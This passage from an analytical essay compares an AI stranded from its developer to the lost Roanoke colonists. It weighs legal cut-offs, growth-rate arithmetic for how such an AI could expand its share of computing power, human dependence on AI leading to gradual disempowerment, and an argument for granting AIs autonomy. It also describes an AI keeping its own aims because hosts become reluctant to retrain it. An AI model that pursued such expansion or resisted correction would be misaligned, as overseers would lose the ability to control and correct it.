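*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal system that would deliberately cut off a stranded AI. An agent detached from the person or company responsible for it would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and every service covered by the rules would then refuse to deal with it. The proposal leaves open whether the law should one day recognise such an agent as a person.

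An AI without legal standing could still trade through a person or company that signed its contracts and held its money. That would keep it running, but on the intermediary's terms. The colonists might have been similarly dependent on a chief who controlled trade, as Granganimeo did when he took the presents meant for his men. The case for living peacefully within the law therefore depends at least as much on the hosts' choices as on the AI's needs.

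### How a small share grows or shrinks

A stranded AI might begin with a tiny share of its hosts' computing power. That share would increase only if the AI's computing power grew faster than the rest. The following calculation does not come from the AI literature.

Suppose the newcomers grow at a continuous rate *a* and the hosts at a rate *b*. The newcomers' odds are their share divided by the hosts' share, so a share of 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99. After *t* years, the odds are the starting odds multiplied by e<sup>*dt*</sup>, where *d* = *a* − *b*. If both groups grow at the same rate, *d* is zero and 1 per cent stays 1 per cent, just as the colonists' share of ancestry could have held steady.

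For the share to reach half, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, so e<sup>*dt*</sup> must equal 99. This takes ln(99)/*d*, or 4.595/*d*. With an advantage of 10 per cent a year, that is about 46 years.

| Advantage in growth rate | Time for 1% to reach 10% | Time for 1% to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 1% a year | 240 years | 460 years |
| 10% a year | 24 years | 46 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 9.2 years |

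Human populations rarely grow by more than 4 per cent a year, so settlers without reinforcements could not keep growing 10 per cent a year faster than their hosts. With an advantage of 1 per cent a year, a group that started with a 1 per cent share of the population in 1587 would still be a minority today. An AI doesn't have this limit, because software can copy a model's weights in minutes. But each running copy needs chips and electricity, so the AI's growth rate depends on who controls the computing power.

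If its hosts let the AI keep only its original chips while the rest of the world's computing power grew by 30 per cent a year, its share would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent in ten years. Failing chips would make the decline faster. To gain the 10 per cent advantage in the table, the AI would have to expand its computing power by 40 per cent a year, which would require someone to sell it chips.

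A stranded AI might struggle to earn enough to expand. A reader of *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* pointed out that, without legal intervention, AIs would probably earn no more than subsistence wages, which for an AI means the cost of running it. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and its hosts also have the weights, they can start their own copy whenever it charges more than $1. The stranded AI might then have nothing left to spend on expansion unless it could do something valuable that its hosts' own systems could not.

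### Hosts who come to rely on the AI

An AI could become important without a large share of the computing power if its hosts came to depend on its work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs replaced workers, these institutions would have less reason to look after people. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and people would stop learning skills they expected machines to take over.

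The Croatoan do not seem to have faced a similar risk. They wanted English metal, but they had lived without it and could do so again. The danger would have come later, if a generation had grown up with iron tools and nobody remembered how to make the old ones. An AI could bring its hosts to that point much sooner, because copies of one system can replace thousands of workers at once, while a human expert takes years to train. An AI also doesn't age, so nothing like an old smith's death would regularly test whether anyone else could do the work.

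However, the argument fits a stranded AI less well than AIs in general. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. An AI without a developer would miss that progress unless it could improve itself or its hosts improved it. Newer systems would overtake it, and its hosts would probably switch to them. They would be most likely to keep it in jobs where replacing it is risky or expensive, as banks do with some old software.

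Kulveit and colleagues' argument also explains the hosts' reliance on an AI better than it explains how the AI would keep its own aims, since it doesn't require the AI to have any. An AI could keep its own aims because nobody retrained it, and the more its hosts relied on it, the more reluctant they might be to risk changing it. It is plausible that hosts would rely on an AI that kept its own aims, but the evidence for the reliance and for the lasting aims comes from different sources, and no one has observed the two together.

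Barnett thinks a loss of human influence need not be a disaster. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he compares it to the decline of landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, when many lost power but grew richer. The comparison depends on property rights lasting, which the aristocrats could usually count on. The Native peoples of the Carolina coast lost that security once enough English settlers had arrived.

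### An AI made by its hosts

The Roanoke comparison may fail for the more basic reason that a stranded AI might already belong to its host society. The colonists came from another continent and had to learn their hosts' language, whereas the AI would have learned from its hosts' own writings before anyone abandoned it. Its developer would usually be a company in the same society, and it would have no separate people to go back to. Its position might be closer to that of a local child who has lost their parents than that of a shipwrecked foreigner.

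Barnett also asks why people let children grow up and gain power but would deny the same freedom to an equally capable AI. He thinks the usual answer, that children tend to grow up with worthwhile goals and an AI might not, rests on doubtful assumptions. But he accepts that people have long experience of raising children and none of raising AIs, which is a good reason for caution. Learning from human writing gives an AI detailed knowledge of what people value, but does not guarantee that it shares those values.

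The objection is right about culture but weaker about support. England mattered to the Roanoke colonists because it could send ships, and a developer can likewise supply, repair or recall its AI. Losing that support would change the AI's position even if everyone involved spoke the same language. The comparison would also be closer if a company in one country collapsed while people in another kept running its model.

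A bigger problem for the comparison is that an AI doesn't have generations. The colonists could have become Croatoan through marriages, births and deaths, without anyone planning it. An AI has no children who belong to both sides by birth, and it need never die. The nearest equivalent to a child would be a model trained on the output of both the stranded AI and its hosts' systems, but somebody would have to decide to build it.

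The hosts might still come to see the AI as kin. Leibo and colleagues imagine a persistent AI that has looked after a community's history and language for generations, until the young people regard it as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it. In 2017, New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. An AI could become part of a community this way without any change to its weights, whereas the colonists' descendants would have become Croatoan by ceasing to be English.
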